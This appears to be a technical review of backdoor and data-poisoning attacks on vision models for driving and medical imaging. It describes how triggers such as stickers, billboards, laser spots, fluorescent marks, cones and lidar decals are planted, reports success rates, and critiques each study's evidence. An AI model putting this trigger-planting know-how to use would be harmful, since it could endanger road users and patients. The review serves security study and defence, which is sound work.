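# Backdoor poisoning of training data for autonomous driving and medical imaging

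## How poisoned training data changes what a model does

In data poisoning, an attacker alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a sticker on a sign or an object beside the road. The model works normally when the trigger is absent.

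In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Backdoors in image classifiers followed with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which described a classifier trained to read stop signs as speed limits if they carried a special sticker. Driving systems and diagnostic software both rely on models of this kind. Many people handle the training images for these systems, and a wrong output can injure someone.

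### How an image classifier learns, and where it sits

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image as numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "stop sign" and "speed limit", or "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Between input and output lie millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Nobody writes down a rule for what a stop sign looks like. Developers collect images, people attach the correct label to each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the weights θ that minimise

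L(θ) = Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

where xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. The algorithm scores a batch of images, computes the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

Developers then test the model on images they held back from training. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security caution in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that such a test gives only heuristic guarantees. A model can score well because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no causal link to it. A backdoor is a shortcut that someone planted deliberately, but models can also learn shortcuts without an attacker. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the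 final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass.

In a car, the classifier is usually one part of a chain of processing stages. Cameras and other sensors feed a perception stage, which finds and names signs, lights, vehicles and people. A planning stage then chooses a path and a speed, and a control stage steers and brakes. Berghoff's team uses as its running example the sign recogniser, which receives input from the car's own sensors and whose output may drive actuators. No person checks its labels before the planning stage uses them. Some newer designs replace most of the chain with a single network that maps camera images to a driving path, so engineers don't even have an intermediate label to log and inspect.

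After a hospital archives a scan, software may mark a suspicious region, score the likelihood of a disease, or move the scan up or down the reading list before a radiologist reads it and signs a report. The radiologist can overrule the software, but a scan that the software has moved to the bottom of the list still waits longer to be read, even if the radiologist would have considered it urgent.

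### What a backdoor does to the training problem

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, a study of chest radiographs, write the planting of a trigger as a masking formula:

x' = x(1 − m) + r·m

Here x is the clean image, r is the trigger and m is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger sits and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, so the formula replaces the pixels under the trigger and leaves the rest unchanged. A 3 by 3 pixel trigger in a 224 by 224 image changes 9 of 50,176 pixels. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) adds a transparency α between 0 and 1, so that the masked area holds a blend, (1 − α)x + αr, and a faint pattern can cover the whole picture. Both versions describe edits to an image file, and a fixed mask can't capture how a real object beside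 a road changes in size, angle and lighting from frame to frame.

The attacker pairs each altered image with the target output t, the wrong label that the trigger should produce. The developer, who knows nothing of this, runs the usual training code on the whole collection, and so minimises a mixed loss:

L(θ) = Σ over clean examples ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) + Σ over poisoned examples ℓ( f(x'ⱼ; θ), t )

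The training loss adds up errors on clean and altered examples without distinguishing between them. Suppose an attacker alters 100 of 10,000 training images, a poisoning rate (the share of training examples that the attacker has altered) of 1%. A model that has learned only the correct rule fits 9,900 labels and misses 100, while one that has learned only "trigger means t" fits those 100 and fails on most of the rest. The loss is lowest for a model that has learned both rules. The second rule is also easy to learn, because all 100 images share one conspicuous pattern and the model need not memorise them individually.

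A backdoor works only if the model can learn a second rule without changing how it classifies genuine images. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) makes this condition precise. To illustrate its simplest case, suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and answers "speed limit" if the sum is positive and "stop" if it is negative. If one corner pixel is 0 in every genuine image, its weight can take any value without changing the answer for those images. Now suppose the sums for genuine images run from −5 to +5, and the attacker adds stop signs labelled "speed limit" with that pixel set to 1. A weight of +10 on the pixel makes the classifier answer "speed limit" for all of them. It then fits both the clean and the poisoned examples without error, which Manoj and Blum describe as "learning two classifiers in one".

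They generalise the spare pixel to a quantity they call memorization capacity. This is the number of separate groups of inputs outside the range of genuine data that a family of models can label arbitrarily while still labelling the genuine data correctly. No backdoor of this kind can succeed where that capacity is zero, and the paper gives some natural learning problems where attacks fail. Image networks appear to have ample capacity. Berghoff and colleagues note that VGG-16, a widely used object recogniser, has about 135 million weights, and that natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images.

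In Manoj and Blum's theoretical setting, an attacker must poison a minimum number of examples, but their share of the training set can shrink towards zero as the clean data grow. Researchers dispute whether attacks on real systems depend on the number or the share. The theorems cover two-class problems and a learner that minimises its training error. They explain why backdoors are possible but give no success rate for any actual network. In Truong's experiments, the success rate varied widely with the architecture, trigger pattern and training method, so a poisoned dataset doesn't guarantee a working backdoor.

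### Four attacks that are often confused

A stop sign will serve to separate them.

A backdoored driving model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies those that carry the trigger. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the scene in front of the car. NIST's taxonomy describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. In the basic version, the altered images also have wrong labels, which a careful reviewer could spot. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct and only the image or the scene is changed. The trigger appears with the target class often enough for the model to link the two. According to NIST, this typically takes more poisoned examples but assumes a more realistic attacker, who cannot change the labels.

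Label flipping changes the labels of training images but not the images themselves. An attacker labels some stop signs as speed limits, or one class of skin lesion as benign, and the model learns the error. The attack needs no trigger, so nobody has to be present at the junction or in the clinic later, and the harm falls on every case of the affected kind. NIST notes that degrading a whole model by flipping labels at random may require changing a large percentage of the data. Flipping labels works well when it targets a few chosen cases. It can also overlap with backdoor attacks. Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger, such as a red car, already occurs in some of the images, so the attacker only has to mislabel those.

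An attacker can also poison training data to make the model bad at everything. Security writers call this an attack on availability because the purpose is to make the system unusable. It is the easiest kind to notice, since accuracy and similar scores fall sharply. Berghoff and colleagues point to a narrower variant that degrades only one class. If stop signs make up 2% of a test set and the model gets half of them wrong, overall accuracy drops by one percentage point, which a developer might put down to chance. Scoring each class separately is an easy way to catch this, because accuracy on stop signs drops by half, but it does not detect a backdoor.

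Evasion attacks, also called adversarial examples, alter a model's inputs after deployment and leave its training data untouched. The attacker studies the finished model, or their own copy of it, and searches for a small change to the input that changes the output. A sticker on a stop sign could belong to an evasion attack or a backdoor attack, and the two would look the same to a driver. An evasion attacker has to find a weakness the model already has and use whatever odd pattern exploits it, while a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger first and trains the weakness into the model. Because the two can be hard to tell apart from outside, Reese's programme had to make its test models resistant to adversarial examples. Otherwise, a backdoor detector might have been reacting to a model's ordinary vulnerability to them.

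### Who can reach the data

Which of these attacks a person can carry out depends on what they can change. An annotator can usually change only the labels, while someone at a junction can change the scene but not its label. A dataset's supplier can change both images and labels, and a model's supplier can deliver weights that already contain a backdoor, without supplying poisoned data.

Berghoff and colleagues treat it as a fundamental question whether the developer controls the environment where the data are collected. Developers of driving systems mostly do not, because recording vehicles use public roads, where anyone can put an object next to a traffic light. Clinical images come from a closed institution, so only people with access to the scanner, the archive or the export can tamper with them. Those people can have motives to do so. Nwadike and colleagues list companies that seek approval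 for a drug or device, and insurers or practitioners whose payments depend on diagnoses.

Developers often send images to outside contractors for labelling, or let software propose the labels. Berghoff and colleagues recommend examining the automated routines and the reliability of the staff, and checking random samples of the labels. But at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a random check of 1,000 labels has a 37% chance of including no poisoned examples. Reviewers may also mistake poisoned labels for honest errors, since Berghoff and colleagues cite label noise as high as 30% in some datasets. Checking labels can't detect clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct.

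**Public datasets.** Developers often train a model on a large public dataset and then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller in-house dataset. Truong and colleagues designed their experiments around this case, with an attacker who has tampered with the public data. Large datasets can also change after publication. Reese's report describes datasets whose files are spread over many servers under different domain names. When a domain name lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve altered files to every developer who still downloads from that address.

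A developer who downloads a pretrained network instead of using public data directly can still import a backdoor through its weights, even if the in-house images are clean. Training the network gives an attacker more power than access to the data alone. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that implements 20 attacks and 32 defences, therefore separates attackers who can only manipulate the data from those who also control the training process and can optimise the trigger and weights together. Results for the second group are weak evidence of what a rogue annotator could do, so it matters which kind of attacker an experiment assumes.

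Privacy law makes it hard to pool patient images, so hospitals sometimes use federated learning, in which each site trains a model on its own patients' images and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. The server therefore cannot inspect the images. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in healthcare language models, warns that malicious insiders or outsiders can inject updates that bias diagnoses or embed hidden triggers. The review covers text models, but imaging consortia exchange weight updates in the same way.

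Developers update models after deployment with data from operation, because roads, scanners and patient populations change. In an example NIST gives from industrial plants, detectors that learn from recent sensor readings can learn to treat an attacker's false readings as normal, and then miss the real attack. A driving model retrained on its fleet's recordings, or a diagnostic tool retrained on last year's cases, could be poisoned in the same way, although NIST's example involves neither.

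Insiders can be present at each of these points, and they already have legitimate credentials. In November 2025, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations issued guidance that lists model poisoning among the threats to AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026).

### Measuring a backdoor, and why routine tests miss it

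Researchers who test backdoors report clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and an attacker can use it to judge whether the poisoned model will pass inspection. ASR is the share of test inputs with the trigger that yield the target output.

The second number has no single definition. Truong's team counts the triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, and leaves out images that belonged to that class anyway, since the trigger has nothing to change there. Nwadike's radiographs can show several of 14 diseases at once, so a single winning class does not exist. There the ASR is

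ASR = (triggered images without disease t for which the model gives t a probability of at least p) / (all triggered images without disease t)

with p set at 0.6 or 0.9. The choice of p matters a good deal. A control without any trigger still reached an average of 0.57 at the lower threshold and 0.27 at the higher one, at its highest point during training. An ASR of 0.6 from that setup would be close to no effect, and a bare percentage without its control is hard to interpret.

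Truong's 10% "poison-rate" refers only to the target class and corresponds to roughly 2% of all training images in their flower dataset.

Now take the developer's side. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues set out, the user accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a target. Suppose that one scene in a million contains the trigger, and that the developer draws 10,000 test scenes at random. The chance that the test set contains the trigger at all is

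1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. In 99 tests out of 100 the backdoor has no opportunity to show itself, however reliable it is. For a 95% chance of including even one triggered scene, the developer would need about 3 million. And one triggered scene among 10,000 costs 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, a single error among the many that any model makes.

The one-in-a-million figure applies to ordinary traffic. It doesn't predict how often the trigger will appear during an attack, because an attacker can bring the object to a chosen junction on a chosen day. A random test estimates the average error under normal conditions, so it doesn't measure the error when an attacker has placed the trigger.

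A larger test set may not reveal a backdoor if it comes from the same source as the training data. Developers commonly split one collection into training and test sets. If the collection is poisoned, the test set also contains triggered images with the attacker's labels, so the scoring program counts the backdoored answer as correct. Truong and colleagues found only a minimal gap between accuracy on poisoned and on clean validation images.

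Testing against correct labels would expose the errors, but an overall score can still hide them when few test images contain the trigger. Nwadike and colleagues mixed triggered radiographs into a test set and scored the model against the true diagnoses. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for chance ranking and 1.0 for perfect ranking. The best score during training was 0.852 with one triggered image in a thousand and 0.847 with one in a hundred, a difference few reviewers would question. The score fell clearly only with one in ten, to 0.761.

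## Traffic lights and signs: experiments on datasets and in simulators

Gu and colleagues built their stop-sign backdoor using a public collection of 8,612 US traffic-sign images. They trained Faster R-CNN to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. This network first proposes regions of an image that may contain an object, then classifies each one. To poison the data, they pasted a small picture, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. They trained three networks this way, with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as the triggers.

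The network with the yellow square classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. The rate was 94.2% for the bomb and 93.7% for the flower. Average clean accuracy was 89.3% with the yellow square, 87.1% with the bomb and 90.2% with the flower, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so a buyer who checked only the average would probably have accepted any of the three poisoned networks. A buyer who scored each class separately would have noticed that the bomb network classified only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs correctly, against 88.3% for the clean network. With only one network per trigger, though, nobody can tell how much of that twelve-point fall was due to the poisoning and how much to chance in training.

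A sticker hides part of the sign, which lowers accuracy somewhat even without a backdoor. In a second version of the attack, where any wrong label counted as a success, Gu's team found that stickers reduced a clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network scored 1.3% on stickered images. The sticker itself therefore accounts for about eight points of the drop, and the poisoned training accounts for the rest. The team also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow note on it, which a backdoored network classified as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, and other groups later tested physical triggers much more thoroughly.

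### Backdoors that survive retraining

Gu's team also tested whether their backdoor survives fine-tuning. They replaced the last layers of the US network and retrained those layers on clean Swedish signs in five categories. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while one built from a US network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Retraining weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. The trigger now caused a general loss of accuracy instead of a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a version in which the team had amplified the backdoor directly in the weights. That version was also less accurate on clean signs, at 68.3%.

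Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, designed a "latent backdoor", which takes effect only after a developer retrains the network. The attacker starts from a network that recognises 43 classes of German signs and trains it so that the trigger produces, in an inner layer, nearly the same pattern of activity as a particular US sign. The released network has no output for the US sign yet, only for German ones, so no test of its outputs can reveal the backdoor. A developer then downloads the network, adds 17 classes of US signs and retrains only the last two of its eight layers on clean images. As the network learns to associate that inner pattern with the US sign's label, it associates the trigger with the label too.

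In this test, the retrained network assigned all the triggered images to the target class, an ASR of 100%. Its clean accuracy was 85.6%, against 84.7% for a network retrained from a German model without a backdoor. The 340 test images were German signs with a square trigger in one corner that covered 4% of the picture, and Yao and colleagues note that triggered images from the US test data gave the same ASR. The attacker used 50 images of the target sign. With one image, the ASR averaged 70.1% over 20 runs.

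The result is strong, but it depends on a capable attacker. When Yao's team used randomly generated patterns as triggers, the ASR stayed below 20%, so the attacker has to compute a pattern that suits the network, and also needs control of the original training to plant it. A contractor who labels images could not do this. The finding matters mainly to a developer choosing where to get a pretrained model. The developer's choice of which layers to retrain also matters. In a face recognition test, retraining any layer earlier than the one that held the backdoor cut the ASR to zero, with some loss of accuracy. Yao and colleagues did not report that test for road signs.

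### A rain filter that repaints a red light

Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trojan Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, attacked an earlier stage, the software that cleans up the camera image before any classifier receives it. Their main example was a network that removes raindrops. It learns from pairs of pictures of the same scene, one with drops on the lens and one without, so there are no class labels to flip. Ding and colleagues altered 6.25% of the pairs so that a red light in the wet picture became green in the dry one. The trained network removed raindrops and also turned red lights green. Another version changed a 30 km/h sign to 80 km/h.

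The survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes this work as a backdoor that rainy weather activates. That description doesn't match the experiments, where the network was built to remove rain. The basic version has no trigger and repaints red lights whenever it runs, so a test drive past a few red lights would probably expose it. The version with a trigger responds to a cartoon pattern that appears with the lights. Perhaps the description refers to a car that switches the filter on only in wet weather and so would go wrong only then.

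The scoring leaves more doubt than the pictures in the paper suggest. Ding and colleagues used the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images are, and calculated

(S_out − S_in) / S_out

where S_in is the similarity between the original object and the picture the attacker wants, and S_out is the similarity between the network's output and that picture. The score for the traffic light was 65.6%, which works out to an output nearly three times as similar to the attacker's green light as the input had been. With the cartoon trigger it was 61.5%. For the speed-limit sign it was only 9.5%, partly because a 30 sign and an 80 sign look much alike to begin with. The filter's ordinary work hardly suffered: similarity to the correct dry picture fell by less than half a percent in every version.

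The study did not run a classifier on the repainted lights, so it gives no attack success rate (ASR) in the ordinary sense. The outputs can be much closer to green lights on average and still include many half-changed lamps that a classifier would label red or fail to recognise. The study is best taken as evidence that a filter can learn a second task from altered image pairs.

### Bait and Switch: billboards beside the lights

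All of these attackers could edit the training data or the weights. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change only the street. The team, which includes a co-author of *BadNets*, worked in CARLA, an open simulator for urban driving.

The researchers first trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to classify traffic lights in images from a car's camera as red, yellow or green. The training images came from a simulated town with 24 traffic lights. The network scored 99.57% in that town but only 65.51% in a second town with 37 lights. A developer would want to retrain it on images from the second town, which gives an attacker a chance to poison the training data. People label all of the new images correctly.

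During data collection, the attacker controls electronic billboards next to some of the lights and shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. The picture perfectly predicts the light's color at those junctions, so the attacker has planted a shortcut by clean-label poisoning. Once the retrained cars are on the road, the attacker changes the pairings and shows the cat with green, the fish with red and the dog with yellow.

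The experiment has a good control. A network retrained without poisoned images scored 98.25% on test images that had the billboards in them, so the billboards are not simply a distraction. Patel and colleagues then poisoned between 3 and 37 of the lights and measured accuracy with the pictures reordered:

| Lights with billboards during retraining | Share of the town's lights | Accuracy at those same lights | Accuracy across the town | Accuracy with billboards moved a few metres |
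|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | not applicable | 35% |

The loss function explains why poisoning three lights is enough to do damage. The network could reduce its errors at the other 34 lights only by using the lamps, but at the poisoned ones the billboard also indicated the right answer, and it is larger than the lamps. Nothing in the training discouraged the network from using both. The figures for the whole town suggest that the reliance on billboards carried over to the other lights. If each light supplied the same number of images, 85% overall and 77% at the poisoned lights imply about 86% at the 34 lights that had no billboard in training. That is twelve points below the control, though the attacker would need to put billboards at those lights too during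 the attack.

A network that relied only on the billboards would score 0%, because the new order never pairs a picture with its old colour. The worst result, 33.89% with all 37 lights, is well above that, but it is close to the 33.3% that a network would score by guessing or always answering "red", since the images were divided equally among three colours. Patel and colleagues don't report which colours the network confused, so this result rules out complete dependence on the billboards but doesn't show whether the network still used the lamps. The other results are clearer, since a network can't score between 62% and 77% with misleading billboards unless it reads the lamps much of the time.

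The accuracy figures give a rough estimate of how often the network follows the billboard. If it does so in a share q of the test images and is otherwise as accurate as the control, its accuracy is 0.9825 × (1 − q). An accuracy of 77% then gives a q of 22%, and 62% gives 37%. The true shares are lower if the network made some of the errors without following the billboard.

Before any retraining, the network's accuracy in the new town was 65.51%. With 3 or 5 poisoned lights, the retrained network still did better than that under attack. With 9 or 18 it did slightly worse, so the attack cancelled the benefit of retraining. A developer who saw 65.51% would never have deployed the original network, but the poisoned one might look fine in tests. Patel and colleagues do not report its accuracy when no billboard is in view. One would expect it to be high, but without that figure the claim that the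 backdoor stays hidden is an inference.

The errors may also be less dangerous than the example in the paper suggests. Patel and colleagues introduce the attack with a car that mistakes a red light for green. In the arrangement they tested, however, a red light appeared beside the fish billboard, which had previously been paired with yellow. A network that followed the billboards would answer "yellow" at a red light, "green" at a yellow one and "red" at a green one. The accuracy figures count all these mistakes equally, although stopping at a green light and speeding up at a yellow one pose quite different risks.

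Retraining less of the network reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With 18 lights poisoned, accuracy at those lights was 73.7% when the team retrained 21% of the weights, 65.7% when they retrained 42%, and 62.4% when they retrained all of them. Other billboard pictures worked about as well as the animal pictures.

The retraining set held 37,200 images, but they provide much less evidence than 37,200 separate scenes would, because the simulator recorded 60 frames a second and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. That many consecutive frames would cover just over ten minutes of driving. The number of lights is a better guide to how much independent evidence there is. The team also retrained on images from only one town. If a company pooled images from hundreds of towns, the three bad junctions would make up a much smaller share of the data, and we can't tell from this experiment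 whether the shortcut would survive.

### Little has followed on traffic lights

No poisoning study of traffic lights from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed up on these results. The nearest recent work, *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), presents an evasion attack that uses printed patches to fool traffic-light detectors after training. It notes that even evasion attacks on the neural networks that recognise lights have received much less attention than other ways of disrupting them. One earlier study it describes trained its models on only 477 synthetic images from CARLA.

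Researchers have moved on to other parts of the driving task. *FIGhost* (2025) puts triggers on physical signs with fluorescent ink, and *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses mud and traffic cones as triggers. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the movements of other cars as the trigger, and *BadDreamer* (2026) poisons models that predict how a scene will develop. The overview *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists data poisoning as one type of attack and illustrates it with traffic data and laser scans. The main evidence on traffic lights is still a six-year-old simulation with one small network.

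### From a classifier's score to a moving car

Patel and colleagues ran an open-loop test, scoring the classifier's predictions on recorded data. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what happens next. No car in their simulator braked or accelerated in response to the classifier's output, so an accuracy of 77% does not measure how often a car would run a red light or crash.

A car approaching a junction receives many images of the same light and can combine them. If the classifier is wrong in 23% of images and the errors are independent, a majority vote over nine images would be wrong only about 3.5% of the time. But a billboard stays in view during the whole approach, so a network that misreads the light in one frame may misread it in nearly every frame, and voting would then help very little. Both cases would produce the same 77% in the table, and only separate results for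 each approach to a junction could distinguish them. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, say that research on lights and signs generally neglects how images follow one another in time, as well as cameras with different fields of view.

A second camera helps if its view differs from the first camera's. Two wide-angle cameras would both have the billboard in view, and if their networks were trained on the same images, they would tend to make the same mistake. A telephoto camera might show the traffic light without the billboard.

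Maps protect signs better than lights. If the car's map records a stop sign at a junction but the classifier reports a speed limit, the planning software can detect the mismatch and slow down anyway. A map can't contain a light's current colour, but it can be used to locate the light in the camera image. This may matter more for *Bait and Switch* than any other feature of a real car. The tested network, as Patel and colleagues describe it, classified the camera image with the billboard in it. A system that classified only a small region around the lamps would discard most of the billboard first. Whether the attack would still work is an open question that would be easy to test.

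Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar can detect an obstacle that a poisoned camera network misses. Cao and colleagues list this combination of sensors among the obstacles to attacking a real car, along with changes in weather, lighting, distance and angle. Neither lidar nor radar can distinguish a red lamp from a green one, so the car depends on its cameras for the colour unless the traffic light also broadcasts its state by radio. If the car misreads the light, the other sensors could still detect crossing traffic and prevent a collision.

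Researchers could run the missing experiment in CARLA. They would connect the poisoned classifier to the simulated car's brakes, give the car a map and a second camera, and count how often it enters a junction on red with and without the billboards.

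## Traffic signs, lanes and lidar: tests with physical triggers

A network that learned its trigger from edited images may not respond to a real object, whose apparent size, angle and lighting change as a car approaches. Gu and colleagues triggered a backdoor with a real yellow note on a stop sign, but only in one photograph. Later teams took hundreds of photographs and lidar recordings, and one team let vehicles drive with a backdoored network. Six of these studies cover signs, lane markings and lidar. Other groups have tried stickers, footballs and balloons as triggers, according to *FIGhost*'s comparison of earlier attacks.

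### Marks and laser spots on signs

A sticker on a sign is always visible, so a passer-by may notice it before the attack. Two teams instead used fluorescent marks, which are invisible until someone shines a suitable lamp on them.

*FIGhost* tested two object detectors, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN, and two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which answer written questions about a picture. The team trained versions of each to ignore a marked sign, to report a stop sign where the sign was blank, or to misread other signs as stop signs. They took 104 photographs of the lit marks on a closed road, with the camera and the lamp 5 metres from the sign. The ASR, the share of triggered images that produced the intended error, was between 94% and 100% for every model and goal.

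The attacker in that study controls the whole training process, whereas Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *FRBAT*, assumed an attacker who can only alter the training data. They poisoned 5% of the images in three sets of road signs, from Germany, Belgium and China, and trained four image classifiers on each set. For each country, the classifiers labelled an average of about 97% of altered test images as the attacker's chosen sign. With 1% poisoned, the rate for one classifier was 91% on the German signs but 9% on the much smaller Belgian set. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the number of poisoned images matters as well as their share.

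Wu and colleagues then put a sign on a tripod outdoors and photographed it from 1 to 4 metres away, at angles of up to 25 degrees to either side. By day, the ASR was 90% to 100% at 1 and 2 metres. The team gave no daytime rate for 3 and 4 metres because the marks were not clearly visible. At night, the ASR at 4 metres ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the angle. The rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten photographs per position, in which case a single photograph would change the rate by about 10 percentage points.

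*FIGhost* reports better results at a greater distance, and the amount of daylight may explain the difference. Its main test used a light level of 1,000 lux. Three of its models scored 96% to 100% at that level and 84% to 90% at 3,000 lux, the brightest setting tested. Full daylight is generally above 10,000 lux. The same three models scored 94% to 96% in sunny weather, higher than at 3,000 lux, so the team probably took the sunny photographs where little direct light reached the sign. Across all four models, the rates were 89% to 93% in rain and 88% to 92% in fog. Together, the two studies are good evidence that such marks work at dusk or at night, but it is uncertain whether they work in bright daylight.

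In *LASERGUIDER*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a spot of laser light as the trigger, which a person can aim at a sign from more than 30 metres away. They drew coloured spots on 806 (5%) of 16,130 training images of Chinese road signs and changed the labels of those images to "stop and yield". To test the network, they photographed real laser spots on real signs from 5 to 30 metres away and cropped the 676 pictures so that the sign filled most of the frame. The attack success rate was the share of these pictures, excluding those of genuine "stop and yield" signs, that the network labelled "stop and yield". It stayed below 40% with the first version of the drawn spots, but rose to 90.5% for red, 93.2% for green and 95.3% for blue after the team adjusted how the spots looked.

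The team chose those adjustments by their score on the same photographs used for the final test, so the higher figures are too favourable. Picking the best of a few dozen variants on more than 200 photographs per colour could add a few points by luck, but not fifty. More seriously, all the photographs came from one phone and three laser pointers, and the adjusted spots may suit that equipment. Xu and colleagues also trained three other networks on the adjusted spots and got rates between 71% and 99.5%, so the improvement was not specific to one network. But they used the same photographs, and it is unclear how well the attack would work with another camera in another street.

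Some failures came from spots that were too bright or too dim for the network to detect. In at least one case, an overexposed spot looked like the arrow on a different sign, and the network predicted that sign instead.

This study has the best evidence on false activations, in which something other than the trigger sets off the backdoor. A clean network gave the attacker's label to none of the laser photographs. A network trained on red spots gave it to 5% of the pictures with green spots, and one trained on green spots gave it to 2% of the pictures with red spots. The networks had evidently learned the spot's colour as well as its presence. Sun glare and reflected tail lights would be a harder test.

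### Cones and mud beside the lane

A lane detector outputs the positions of points along the lane lines rather than a class, so an attacker tries to make the detected line bend the wrong way, move sideways or disappear.

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues used two traffic cones as the trigger, in an arrangement they had not found in common driving datasets. They inserted the cones into between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%) in TuSimple, a public set of highway scenes, and redrew a lane line in each. They then trained four research models with different designs on the poisoned dataset.

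The paper's introduction gives a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned, but the results tables list the angle between the correct and predicted directions of travel instead of a success rate. On 50 images with the cones, the backdoored models had an average error of 18.5 to 25.7 degrees, depending on the design. Clean models were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on triggered images. Even 20 poisoned images produced average errors of 16 to 25 degrees.

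Han and colleagues argue that two attacks with the same success percentage can have very different effects on where a car goes. That is a good reason to report angles, but the 96% figure still lacks a clear definition. The lane labels are points in an image, so the angle seems to be measured in the image too, where perspective distorts it. A 25-degree error there doesn't mean a car would steer 25 degrees off course.

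The team also built a clean-label version. At full size, each poisoned image looks normal, has no cones and is labeled with the correct lane lines. The cones and a different road appear only when the training software shrinks the image. The average errors were 21 to 35 degrees. Checking the images at the size the network receives would reveal the attack.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* comes closest to measuring the gap between images and roads. Its team, which includes researchers at the Chinese carmaker Changan, used an image generator to add mud or cones that blend into the scene. They poisoned 10% of the training data and assumed an attacker who knows which model the developer will use. One attack was meant to shift every detected lane line sideways. With mud as the trigger, its success rate against a detector called LaneATT was 74% on city streets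 and 92% on highways. The team measured success by counting lane points that fell within 20 pixels of their reference position, presumably the shifted position when the trigger was present.

The team then photographed real cones at four closed-road sites, by day and by night. In 100 photographs, the ASR for the same kind of attack on LaneATT was 57%. That is 17 or 35 points lower, depending on the dataset, but the trigger had also changed from mud to cones, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the real road. The team attributes the drop to the network having no training images from the new setting. Adding artificial rain to the photographs reduced the rate to 45%, which the team calls a slight drop, though it removed about a fifth of the successes. Blur and partial obstruction reduced the rate to 48% and 49%.

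The same team rebuilt the 2022 cone attack and tested it with 10% of the data poisoned. On the TuSimple highway images, its average ASR was between 89% and 93% for three detectors and 60% for the fourth. The two teams used different measures, but the original 96% is best read as a result for favourable cases.

Cones and mud are common on roads. A backdoor that responded to any cone would cause errors at the first roadworks the car passed, and the developer would notice. Both teams therefore made their triggers distinctive, but neither reports an error rate for ordinary cones in its main results. Without one, it's hard to know whether these backdoors would stay hidden during months of normal driving.

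### A decal for lidar

Lidar records how strongly a surface reflects its pulses, as well as its distance. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues used this in *MOBA*, with a reflective plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign on a car's rear window. They simulated the plate's reflection in a small share of the lidar scans in KITTI, a public driving dataset, and changed the labels. Lidar detectors draw a three-dimensional box around each vehicle, and in most of the tests the attacker's goal was to shrink it. The team then recorded about 500 real samples with a lidar sensor and a camera, placing the plate at various distances and angles.

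The reported success rates are 90% to 94% for three lidar networks and 96% for a network that combines lidar with camera images. These figures measure how much the box shrank, not the share of trials that succeeded, and their meaning depends on how size is measured. A 94% cut in volume, spread evenly over all three dimensions, would make a 4.5-metre car look about 1.8 metres long, while a 94% cut in length would make it look 27 centimetres long. In both cases the network still detects an obstacle, but a following car might misjudge how much room it has. In a separate test meant to make the car disappear altogether, 95% of the boxes vanished.

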